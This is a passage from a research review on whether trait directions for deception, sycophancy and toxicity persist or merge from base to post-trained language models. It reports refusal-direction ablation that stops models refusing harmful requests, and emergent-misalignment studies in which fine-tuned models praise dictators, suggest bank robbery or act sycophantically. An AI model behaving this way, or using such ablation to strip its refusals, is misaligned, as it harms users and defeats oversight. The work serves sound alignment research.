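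Measured reliability varies widely between contrasts, even within the same model, so a figure from one contrast is a poor guide to another. Varshney's refusal directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, computed from 256 prompts per class, had split-half cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, but harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart, with *g*² between about 0.7 and 2.4. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its directions, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial directions derived from images in two of its models.

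To measure reliability, researchers split the examples in half at random, compute a direction from each half, take the cosine *r* between them, and repeat this many times. Each half has only half the data, so *r* is too low for the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to repeated tests of language models, adjusts for this:

full-sample reliability = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

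A split-half cosine of 0.33 corresponds to a full-sample reliability of 0.5. Dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two directions' reliabilities estimates the true cosine. In the example, 0.30 ÷ 0.5 and 0.54 ÷ 0.9 both give 0.6. The split should be by prompt, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another, and dividing them between the halves would make the direction look more reliable than it is.

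Each model needs its own reliability estimate, because a cosine below 1 between two models' directions could mean that the direction changed or that one model gave noisier estimates. Varshney compared the Qwen model with compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. The refusal direction in the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.965 with the one in the original. Directions estimated from separate halves of the data within that copy had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so noise probably didn't explain the whole difference. The same check applies when measuring how well a direction persists from a base model to its post-trained version.

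The correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. That assumption fails if both directions depend on the same unusual prompts or the same neutral responses. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured an error correlation of 0.28 between two scores from the same training run of an image classifier. Such shared errors raise the observed similarity, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reduces the problem by computing both similarities from split data. For traits, this would mean comparing the deception direction from one half of the prompts with the toxicity direction from the other half, then correcting with the split-half cosines.

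The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify, one class of images at a time. In 70 of 100 classes, the corrected correlation had an impossible absolute value above 1, with the largest about 24,000. They prove that estimating the reliabilities from separate data does not fix this, because an estimate just above zero still makes the result enormous. Their own method corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Their work concerns correlations, but correcting a cosine involves the same division. If a base model's toxicity direction has a reliability near zero, collecting more responses is better than correcting the cosine.

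### Shared neutral text and uncentred activations

It is tempting to save effort by subtracting one neutral set from every trait:

deception direction = deceptive mean − neutral mean

toxicity direction = toxic mean − neutral mean

When two trait directions are computed by subtracting the same neutral mean, any error in that mean enters both. If the two trait sets and the neutral set are equal-sized random samples of the same ordinary text, with no trait in any of them, the expected cosine between the directions is still about 0.5. This is because each direction is a difference between two equally noisy means, and the directions share one of those means.

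More data removes this error but not a systematic difference between the trait and neutral responses. If the neutral responses come from the default assistant and all the trait responses come from role-play, every direction includes the difference between role-play and the default. That difference may well be larger in a post-trained model, which has a trained default character. If so, the cosines would rise after post-training even if deception and toxicity had not become more alike. Each trait should have its own opposite, written under a comparable instruction, for example an honest character for the deceptive one and a polite character for the rude one. Moskvoretskii's team uses this method.

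Skipping the subtraction inflates cosines even more, because mean activations usually contain a large component common to nearly all text. Suppose two means share a component of length 10, and each also has its own part of length 1, perpendicular to the shared component and to the other mean's part. Their cosine is 100 ÷ 101, or 0.99, even though the parts specific to each are unrelated. In the Gemma comparison, uncentred vectors for the same character had cosines above 0.99 between the two models, but the three main axes computed after centring had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83.

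Centring can also remove too much. To remove what all text has in common, researchers should subtract an average over text. If they instead subtract the average of the trait directions, they remove the shared good-versus-bad component that they are trying to measure. Three trait directions of equal length with equal pairwise cosines always have cosines of −0.5 after this step, whether they started at 0.1 or at 0.9, so the results would not show a real merger.

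### Layers and activation size

Researchers often choose the layer where steering works best, which varies between models. In the 53-trait study it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The best layer probably differs less between a base model and its post-trained version. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested directions for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Directions from the base model and from the reasoning model both worked best around layer 10 of 32. That result covers one behaviour in one pair of models, so it may not hold for deception or toxicity.

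Choosing the best layer separately for each model can produce a difference between models that comes only from the choice of layer. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions for two kinds of agreement that nearly coincided in early layers and were almost perpendicular in later ones. If the best layer moved from early to late during post-training, the two behaviours would appear to separate even if the geometry of every layer stayed the same. Comparing the models at every layer, or at least at several layers fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

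Activation size affects steering, though it doesn't affect the cosine. Adding a vector of length 5 changes activations a lot if their typical length is 10, but only a little if it is 50. A weak effect after post-training might therefore mean only that the activations have grown. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the steering strength as a fraction of the steered model's typical activation length.

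Even with this adjustment, the models may need different steering strengths. For the impolite vector in Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, the team used 0.15 of the typical length in the base model and 0.7 in the post-trained one. Much stronger steering is more likely to disturb other behaviours, which could make the traits look merged in a cross-steering test. A fairer comparison would steer each model at several strengths and compare the side effects where the target trait has changed by the same amount.

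The side effects of steering also need to be compared with a baseline. The team steered Olmo 3 with random vectors and with vectors from shuffled data, in which each response had a 50% chance of being swapped between the trait and opposite sets. Neither kind raised the traits much, but they lowered sycophancy in 8 of 10 sycophancy tests. If a toxicity vector lowers sycophancy by a few points, that may be because almost any disturbance does.

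### Public model pairs

Developers rarely release two models that differ in only one step of training. To turn a public base model into its chat version, they may use new data, several training objectives and many more updates. Wang and colleagues note that comparing public pairs therefore confounds the training objective with the data mixture, training length and implementation details.

The cosine between two trait directions may really change between a base model and its chat version for reasons unrelated to preference judgements. For example, SFT on thousands of stories whose villains both lie and insult people could bring the directions for those traits closer together before any rater compared two answers. Conversely, midtraining on assistant-style text, as in Olmo 3, can hide part of a change.

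Intermediate checkpoints narrow down when a change occurred, but each stage still combines a new objective with new data. Separating their effects requires controlled runs from one base model, such as those by Wang's team. To test whether penalties on bad behaviour merge traits, one run could use preference pairs that penalise lies and insults, and another could use pairs of the same number and length that penalise something irrelevant, such as British spelling. The results would support the merging hypothesis only if the cosines between trait directions rose more in the first run than in the second.

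### A comparison that addresses these problems

A convincing test would start with matched prompts for deception, sycophancy and toxicity, and for the opposite of each trait, written both as chats and as third-person passages. The base and post-trained models would each write responses, and each would then process the full set from both models. Where the post-trained model refuses, a third model could write the missing responses, but it should write them for both the trait and its opposite, and its text should be treated as a separate source.

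For each combination of reader, writer and format, researchers would extract every direction many times from different halves of the prompts to estimate both the cosines and the reliabilities. They would report the raw and corrected cosines at the same layers in both models, omitting the correction where a reliability is close to zero. For Mahalanobis cosines, they should compute each model's covariance on the same texts, since otherwise a change in the texts could be mistaken for a change in the directions.

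The cosines also need a chance baseline. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* notes that cosines between random directions in *d* dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √*d*, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Against that baseline, almost any overlap looks significant. But if activations vary mainly along 100 directions, as the work on truth probes suggests, directions computed from random groups of responses will have cosines with a standard deviation closer to 0.1. Shuffling the trait labels and repeating the extraction gives a baseline that reflects the actual spread of the activations.

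The test should also include contrasts unrelated to good or bad behaviour, such as past versus present tense, cooking versus sport, and short versus long sentences. The sign of these contrasts is arbitrary, so researchers should compare the absolute values of their cosines. Suppose the corrected cosine between deception and toxicity rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after post-training. If the cosines between unrelated contrasts rise by a similar amount, post-training has probably compressed the activations in general. If they don't rise, and the increase for deception and toxicity appears whichever model wrote the text, those two trait directions have moved closer together. Testing sycophancy would then show whether the change extends to bad traits in general or only to those two.

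## Trait directions that persist from pretraining into the post-trained model

Directions for evil, sycophancy and rudeness extracted from a base model still steer the post-trained model built from it, though often less strongly than the post-trained model's own directions. How much closer together the directions for these bad traits could have moved during post-training depends on how far each one rotated.

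### The Llama 2 comparison of 2023

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The researchers used two-option questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. They presented each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations at those two letters. Because the researchers supplied the answers, neither model could refuse to write examples, and both read the same text apart from the chat model's instruction markers.

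The cosine similarity between a behaviour's vectors in the base and chat models generally fell in later layers, but peaked between layers 7 and 15. The base model's vectors also steered the chat model, mostly between layers 10 and 15. The team took this as a sign that RLHF had changed those layers less than the others.

The evidence is thin for sycophancy. Adding the chat model's own sycophancy vector raised the score of its open-ended answers only from 0.58 to 1.26 on a ten-point scale, so a base-model vector had little effect to reproduce. The corresponding rise for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to itself) was from 2.82 to 4.70. The comparison also matched each behaviour only with itself across the two models, so it tests whether trait directions persist, not how separate they are from each other.

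### Four traits in Olmo 3 and Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced the evil, impolite, sycophantic and humorous directions through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens to about 6 trillion. At the first two checkpoints, the model's responses were incoherent or failed to show the trait, so the team could not compute the directions. At 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, they could extract three of the four. Adding each direction to the checkpoint it came from raised the trait's score by 10 points out of 100 for evil, 12 for sycophantic and 17 for impolite. The humorous direction took longer to emerge, and even at the end of pretraining, adding it raised the score by only 5 points. The directions may exist earlier than these results show, since the method works only once the model can write fluently.

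The cosine between these early vectors and the vector from the end of pretraining started at about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, and then rose steadily. The team also had another model sort the evil responses by motive. In both Olmo 3 and Apertus 8B, cruelty for its own sake became more common as pretraining went on, so the label "evil" covers somewhat different behaviour at different checkpoints.

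The team then added the base model's vectors to the post-trained versions of Olmo 3. They conclude that the same direction persists through every stage and that post-training only adjusts its strength. This claim is stronger than their results support, especially for the earliest vectors. The evil vector taken after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining raised the final model's evil score by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but practically negligible effect. The impolite vectors had no significant effect on the final model until about 3 trillion tokens. Only the early sycophantic vector came near its later strength, with an effect of 4.7 points at 12.6 billion tokens and 7.1 at the end of pretraining.

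Vectors from the end of pretraining did better. The table compares the points they added to each trait's score with the effect of a vector extracted from the steered model itself.

| Trait | Source of the vector | SFT model | DPO model | Final model, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Base model | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Evil | Steered model | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | Base model | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
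| Sycophantic | Steered model | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | Base model | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Impolite | Steered model | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | Base model | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Humorous | Steered model | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

For the evil, sycophantic and humorous traits, the base vector and the final model's own vector used the same layer and strength, so their effects are fairly comparable. In the final model, the base vector had 58% of the effect of the model's own vector for evil, 35% for sycophantic and 13% for humorous.

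If a vector's effect were proportional to its component along the model's own direction, these percentages would be cosines, and the evil and sycophantic directions would have rotated by about 54 and 69 degrees. These angles are rough estimates, because steering is rarely that linear. Part of the shortfall may also come from prompt format, since the base vectors came from passages about Alex and the post-trained models answered in their chat format. But the calculation shows that a vector can still steer a model after the corresponding direction has rotated a long way.

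The impolite results are odd because the SFT model's own impolite vector raised its rudeness by only 2.5 points, while the base model's vector raised it by 20. The team attributes the small increase to SFT suppressing rudeness, but the larger one shows that the SFT model could clearly still be rude. The two vectors were applied at different layers and strengths, which may explain some of the gap. The SFT model's own vector may also have been poor because the model was too polite to produce many good examples of rudeness.

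Individual figures also vary a lot between checkpoints. When applied to the checkpoint it came from, the sycophantic vector added 7 points at 210 billion tokens, 42 at 415 billion and 22 at 1.25 trillion. Differences of a few points between traits or stages are therefore weak evidence.

The traits ranked differently in Apertus. Vectors from the end of its pretraining added 29.8 points for sycophantic and 28.7 for impolite in the post-trained model, but only 4.5 for evil, which had transferred best in Olmo 3. The team steered evil at a lower strength than the other two to keep the text coherent, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the results from the two models are inconsistent about which bad traits persist best.

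The team's evidence on separation in Olmo 3 comes from a two-dimensional map in which nearby points represent similar vectors. On this map, evil and impolite moved in parallel, while sycophantic stayed put. Points that move in parallel keep the same distance from each other, so the map shows that evil and impolite changed together, but it does not show that they converged. In Apertus, the four traits formed cleaner groups and moved less, probably because its first public checkpoint comes later, at 1.4% of pretraining.

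The paper does not report cosine similarities between the vectors for different traits after post-training, or between a base vector and its post-trained counterpart. It reports cosine similarities between traits only for the Olmo 3 base model, as part of a check on whether the choice of judge mattered.

### Truth persists and refusal changes

Du and colleagues measured two directions in the same pairs of models and got opposite results. For the truth direction, they gave the base and post-trained models the same short statements, so the source of the text did not differ. They built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. In all six tests on the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's probe was within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of the post-trained model's own probe. For Mistral 7B, it was within 5 points.

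Steering experiments also showed that the base model's truth direction still works after post-training. When asked whether Paris is in France, the SFT version of Llama answered "TRUE" with near certainty. Steering it with the base model's direction changed the answer to "FALSE" with a probability of 0.99. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch of answer, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 in the fully post-trained model, and that model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88.

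A direction can persist while the activations along it change. On statements about cities, the base probe was 81% accurate in the base model and 96% accurate in the post-trained one. Post-training apparently made true and false statements easier to tell apart along a direction that already existed in the base model.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that this kind of test can miss what post-training adds. They copied the activations for a true statement into a model that was reading a false one, and checked whether the model now judged the statement true. Copying from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. The team concludes that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Similarly, post-training could add a shared component to the deception and toxicity directions. The base model's directions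 might still steer the post-trained model well, so a test that only transfers directions from base to post-trained would miss the addition.

The truth result also has limited bearing on deception, because a model that represents whether someone else's statement about a city is true may not use the same direction when it misleads a user.

For refusal, the team computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then tried adding the direction to make post-trained models refuse harmless requests, and removing it to stop them from refusing harmful ones. The table gives the share of requests that each post-trained model refused.

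| Post-trained model | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 68% | 27% | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In Llama, the base direction had almost no effect, as its low cosine with the post-trained direction would suggest. Some of that low cosine may come from the method, because the team picked the best token position separately for each model. In Llama, this was the fourth-last token of the prompt for the base model and the last token for the post-trained one. But in Gemma, both directions came from the same layer and position, and the base direction still failed.

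The transfer to Qwen partly worked, although the team counts it as a failure. Removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, which is most of the reduction achieved by removing Qwen's own direction. Results for the SFT version of Llama were also mixed. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction did not stop it from refusing 99% of harmful ones.

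Refusal may differ from truth because pretraining exposes a model to many true and false statements but few refusals. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent harmful content rather than the decision to refuse. Later work on refusal examines this distinction. Deception, sycophancy and toxicity are more like truth in this respect, because all three are common in pretraining text. Still, the refusal result is a reason not to assume that every behavioural direction persists because one does.

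### Sycophancy before and after instruction tuning

A direction reflects what many parts of a model together write to the residual stream, so it could persist even if post-training changed which parts produce it. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined one kind of part, the attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

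The team chose four-option science questions that the model answered correctly unless the prompt named a wrong option. One attention head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the last token with its output from the prompt that didn't name a wrong option. A head's score is how far this moves the model's preference back toward the correct answer, from 0 for no recovery to 1 for full recovery.

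High-scoring heads in layers up to 16 carry the stated opinion, and those from layer 17 onwards retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. The team used prompts that stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two options to isolate the retrieval heads.

Both groups were already present in the base model:

| | Opinion heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the two models' top tens | 7 | 9 |
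| Correlation of scores between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average score of the post-trained model's top ten | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average score of the same ten heads in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

Post-training left the retrieval heads almost unchanged and roughly doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. Selecting the strongest heads in one model tends to exaggerate its lead over the other, because some rank highly by chance, but the retrieval heads were selected the same way and showed no gap. The early heads' scores are also consistent with this increase, since they varied about twice as widely in the post-trained model (the fitted line's slope of 1.33 divided by the correlation of 0.68).

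The base model received the assertion "The answer is (B)" as plain text, while the post-trained model received the same words in its chat format, which may account for some of the difference. The base model has no user to flatter, so when it follows the assertion, its behaviour is closer to treating the text as reliable than to sycophancy. Post-training seems to have developed sycophantic agreement partly from this existing tendency.

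The comparison covers one pair of models and one form of sycophancy. When a user asks only "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, the post-trained model relies mostly on different heads, and four of the top ten are the same. The study does not cover toxicity, so it can't show whether the strengthened heads also affect other bad traits.

### How much merging persistence allows

Because the angle between two directions can shrink by no more than the sum of their turns, there is a simple limit for two traits that start at right angles and have the same persistence *p*:

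largest possible new cosine = 2*p* × √(1 − *p*²)

The formula holds when *p* is at least about 0.71. Below that, each direction can turn by more than 45 degrees, and the two could end up identical.

The limit describes the extreme case, in which each direction turns straight towards the other. The deception direction would have to take on part of the old toxicity direction, and the toxicity direction part of the old deception direction. A more natural kind of merging is that post-training adds the same new component to both, for example a general representation of what the assistant would never do. If that component is perpendicular to both old directions, then

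new cosine = *p*² × old cosine + (1 − *p*²)

The table compares the two cases for traits that start at right angles.

| Persistence of both directions | Turn of each | Smallest possible angle | Largest possible cosine | Cosine if both gain the same new component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46° | 0° | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 38° | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 54° | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 74° | 0.28 | 0.02 |

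Even with a persistence of 0.9, two directions that were unrelated before post-training can end up with a cosine of 0.78. A persistence of 0.99 limits that cosine to 0.28, which would still be a noticeable overlap.

The last column, where persistence is 0.9, is more reassuring because a new shared component would raise the cosine only from 0 to 0.19, or from 0.3 to 0.43. If the two directions turned in unrelated ways, the cosine would usually shrink slightly, to about *p*² times its old value. A large rise in the cosine at high persistence therefore requires the two directions to turn towards each other, which would be surprising without some mechanism that caused it.

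When trait directions persist less, the separation between them can change much more. The steering results in Olmo 3 suggested that the base and post-trained directions have a cosine of roughly 0.58 for evil and 0.35 for sycophantic. If the new parts of the two post-trained directions pointed the same way, the cosine between the traits could rise from 0 to about 0.76, even though both base vectors still steer the final model. Successful steering with base vectors is therefore compatible with almost any change in separation.

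These limits mainly help interpret papers that report only persistence, because anyone who has both trait directions from both models can directly compute the cosine between them in each model.

### Deception, sycophancy and toxicity together

A limited search found no study that measures the deception, sycophancy and toxicity directions together in a base model and its post-trained version.

In the closest study, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, from post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In every model, the directions for good traits had positive cosines with one another, as did those for bad traits. Cosines between a good trait and a bad one ranged from −0.20 to −0.45.

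A shared good-versus-bad component would produce this pattern of signs. But the team measured no models from before post-training, so the component could come from pretraining or from post-training. (Their paper uses "base" for a post-trained model before their additional fine-tuning.) The team also computed the directions at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered, and the prompts were system instructions such as "You have no safety constraints", so the directions may reflect what the instructions have in common more than how the model behaves.

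The same team then fine-tuned the models on material such as bad medical advice and tracked how their activations moved along the seven directions. A single axis, running towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation between runs. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems moved the model in nearly the same direction, though less far, so movement along this axis is not always a sign of bad character.

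*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained models. It examines whether the weights behind harmful answers are separable from those behind ordinary skills, but not whether bad traits are separable from one another.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues already have most of what is needed for a first direct test of whether post-training brings trait directions closer together. They extracted evil, impolite and sycophantic vectors at layer 16 from the Olmo 3 base model and from its SFT, DPO and final versions. Comparing the cosine similarities between the three pairs of vectors across the four models would show whether the vectors moved closer together and at which stage. The test would have to use the evil vector as a proxy for deception, and all four models would need the same prompt format.

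## Where the shared good-versus-bad component comes from

Part of the shared good-versus-bad component probably comes from pretraining. Directions for moral, grammatical and economic value already overlap in the base versions of three models. It is less clear how much post-training adds, because most experiments on how one bad behaviour spreads to others start from post-trained models.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

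People can easily distinguish moral goodness from good grammar. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models do too. The first set of test sentences described 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" in the last version. The second set had 68 grammatically correct sentences that included an irrelevant object at one of four prices, such as a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe on a nurse's wrist. Moral value varies independently of grammatical correctness in the first set and of price in the second.

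One group of people rated the first set of sentences for morality and another rated it for grammar. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.05. When models rated the same sentences for both, the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Bad grammar had almost no effect on the models' moral ratings, but immoral content lowered their grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" and 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water that contains an error.

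Similarly, Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings but at most 0.30 with the objects' real prices. However, Qwen3 32B separated grammar from morality, and the effect was not observed in large closed models.

Immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both fairly unusual, so the models might have been reacting only to unlikely text. The correlation was still 0.40 in a subset of sentences chosen to be about equally predictable to Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammar.

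The team then computed a direction for each kind of value from separate material, such as 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions for the moral direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the 68 test sentences' projections onto the moral and grammatical directions peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. This correlation equals the Mahalanobis cosine of the two directions, with the covariance computed from the same sentences.

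The choice of sentences probably inflates this figure. The sentences differ much more in morality than in grammar, so a small moral component in the grammar direction can account for most of the variation in its readings. If activations vary five times as much along the moral direction as at right angles to it, a cosine similarity of 0.2 between the two directions gives a correlation of about 0.7 between their readings. The result shows that moral content affects the grammar readings, but the two directions could still point in very different ways.

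The economic direction behaved less consistently. In Qwen2.5 7B, its readings correlated with the moral readings at 0.37 in layer 9 and at −0.80 in layer 17. Sentences about good deeds therefore had low economic readings at layer 17, although the model's own answers gave them high economic value. This is hard to reconcile with a single axis of goodness throughout the model.

To test whether the overlap affects behaviour, Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction while Qwen2.5 7B rated the sentences. At the best layer, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Intervening in the middle layers also moved its grammar ratings closer to human ratings. The correlation between its moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68, while ratings of unrelated qualities such as animal size did not change.

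The paper describes this as removing the moral direction, but the intervention actually reversed it:

new activation = old activation − 2 × the part along the moral direction

Subtracting that part once would delete it, but this did not work reliably. Reversing it made the price ratings more accurate. If all the moral influence on those ratings passed through this direction at one layer, the reversal should have made good deeds look cheap. The improvement suggests that the reversed part cancelled moral influence that reached the ratings by other routes. Moral information clearly interferes with the other judgements, but a single direction at a single layer probably carries only some of it.

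### The same overlap in base models

Cho and colleagues repeated the activation measurements on the base versions of three models. They did not compare ratings, because base models handle rating scales poorly. In both the base and post-trained versions of every model, moral readings correlated significantly with grammatical and economic readings. The table gives the difference in correlation between the two versions at the reported layers.

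| Model | Moral and grammatical | Moral and economic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 at layer 16 (z = 0.79, not significant) | 0.05 at layer 18 (z = 0.67, not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.15 at layer 23 (z = 3.46) | 0.58 at layer 24 (z = 5.00) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.07 at layer 21 (z = 8.15) | 1.31 at layer 18 (z = 7.58) |

The overlap is equal with and without post-training only in Qwen, though the team's discussion describes it as equal in general. In Mistral Small, the correlation between moral and grammatical readings at layer 21 differs by more than 1 between the two versions. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the two must have opposite signs. Sentences with higher moral readings therefore tended to have higher grammatical readings in one version and lower ones in the other. The appendix text gives the size of each difference but not which version had the higher correlation.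 These figures therefore don't support either merging or separation, but they show that instruction tuning can change the overlap a great deal. Both versions were given the same sentences, so a difference in text source can't explain the change.

The team suspects that the overlap comes from how people use words like "good". Writers apply the word to deeds, sentences and purchases, so a model that learns to predict text may represent all three partly in the same way. If so, the overlap does not require RLHF. The team adds that RLHF could still strengthen it by drawing together representations of things that predict a similar reward, which is also the mechanism behind the merging hypothesis.

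Another of the team's results fits a pretraining origin, though weakly. Models with more pretraining data showed less overlap between moral and grammatical ratings (a correlation of −0.71), while the number of parameters made no difference. However, the Qwen3 models seem to account for most of that trend.

These directions reflect the value of what a sentence describes rather than how the model behaves, but the same explanation could apply to trait directions. People condemn lies and insults in much the same words, so a base model might give deception and toxicity a common component. Consistent with this, the evil and impolite directions developed together during Olmo 3's pretraining. People condemn flattery less often, so sycophancy may have less of that component.

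### Emergent misalignment

If bad traits share a component, training a model on one of them could bring out the others. Something similar happens in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

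*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code.

The effect also appears with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on each subject made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

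Overlapping trait directions would produce some of this spread. If fine-tuning moves a model's activations 10 units along the deception direction, and that direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the toxicity direction, the toxicity reading rises by 3 units. But fine-tuning can also move activations along several directions at once. Nghiem and colleagues found that a single axis still explained 67% to 98% of the differences between their fine-tuning runs after they corrected for the overlap between their seven trait directions. Traits can therefore change together for reasons other than the angles between their directions, so emergent misalignment is only indirect evidence about those angles.

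### A common direction, at least for advice

Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models misaligned by different datasets have similar misalignment directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most cosines between these directions were above 0.8.

Similar models also rely on some of the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head moved the original model towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from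 51% to 13% in the financial copy, from 42% to 11% in the sports copy and from 39% to 23% in the medical copy. This test used only nine prompts, and all three training sets consisted of advice.

Orgad and colleagues found shared components at the level of individual weights. They removed a small set of weights they had identified from one narrow dataset, then fine-tuned the model on another. In most cases this reduced the broad misalignment.

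Li and colleagues tested whether the common direction also appears when the training data differ in format. One of their datasets contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and taste datasets as programming tasks with the same content. The table shows the cosine similarities between the resulting misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

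| Model | Training datasets | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

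The cosine of 0.80 between medical advice and unpopular tastes is surprisingly high, since an unpopular taste, such as liking a badly played recorder, isn't malicious. Much of the apparent agreement probably comes from the conversational format, because the cosine dropped to −0.12 when the tastes appeared as code. A very general component for "bad" things, like the one Cho's team describes, could explain the high cosine, but it should survive the change to code.

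Noise may explain some of the drop, because changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, and a weaker effect is harder to estimate reliably. But noise is a poor explanation for the opposite effects these directions had when they were removed from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Without intervention, 4.5% of that model's answers were misaligned. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model, another misaligned copy of Olmo, raised it to 15.3%.

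The team also found that misalignment was strongest on questions close to the training data, with closeness measured in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the judged evilness of the answers was −0.73. When the team instead used a system prompt to tell four models to be evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil character. The results do seem to rule out a complete switch, but they could also fit a model that adopts a bad character more strongly in contexts that resemble its training.

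Surface features of the data, such as response length, can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. The researchers found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of misalignment.

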